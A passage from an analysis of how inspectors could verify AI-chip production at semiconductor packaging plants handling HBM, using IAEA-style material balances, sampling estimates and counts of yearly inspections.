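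Outsiders therefore already have the basis for several fields in a declaration, and they know the name of a major customer. They don't know how many of the 3.7 million units contain HBM, how much HBM arrives or how many packages fail. Inspectors would need those figures to calculate a material balance.

The burden on ordinary packaging firms may be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to have little effect on other chip production, because inspectors can recognise AI chips by features such as their large HBM capacity. Inspectors can recognise finished packages this way, but a plant that packages phone chips and accelerators on the same machines would still have to keep separate accounts and admit inspectors to shared rooms.

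Sampling only large packages could reduce the disruption. Amkor's original plan would allow at most 232,000 large packages a month. If 8,330 of those were undeclared accelerators, inspectors would need to sample about 63 large packages to have a 90% chance of finding one. If they sampled from all 3.7 million units instead, they would need to sample more than 1,000.

The total number of inspections also looks manageable. Suppose 20 plants handle HBM and are visited monthly, which makes 240 visits a year. If another 300 plants could handle it and each has a 10% chance of a visit in any year, that adds about 30, for a total of about 270. By Baker's figures, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. But visits to chip plants might take longer, and the total excludes inspections of suspected undeclared sites.

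The IAEA can relax its checks at declared facilities once it is confident that a state has no undeclared ones. Ordinary packaging firms might have to wait a long time for the same relief, because inspectors would find it hard to rule out a small undeclared packaging line elsewhere in the country.
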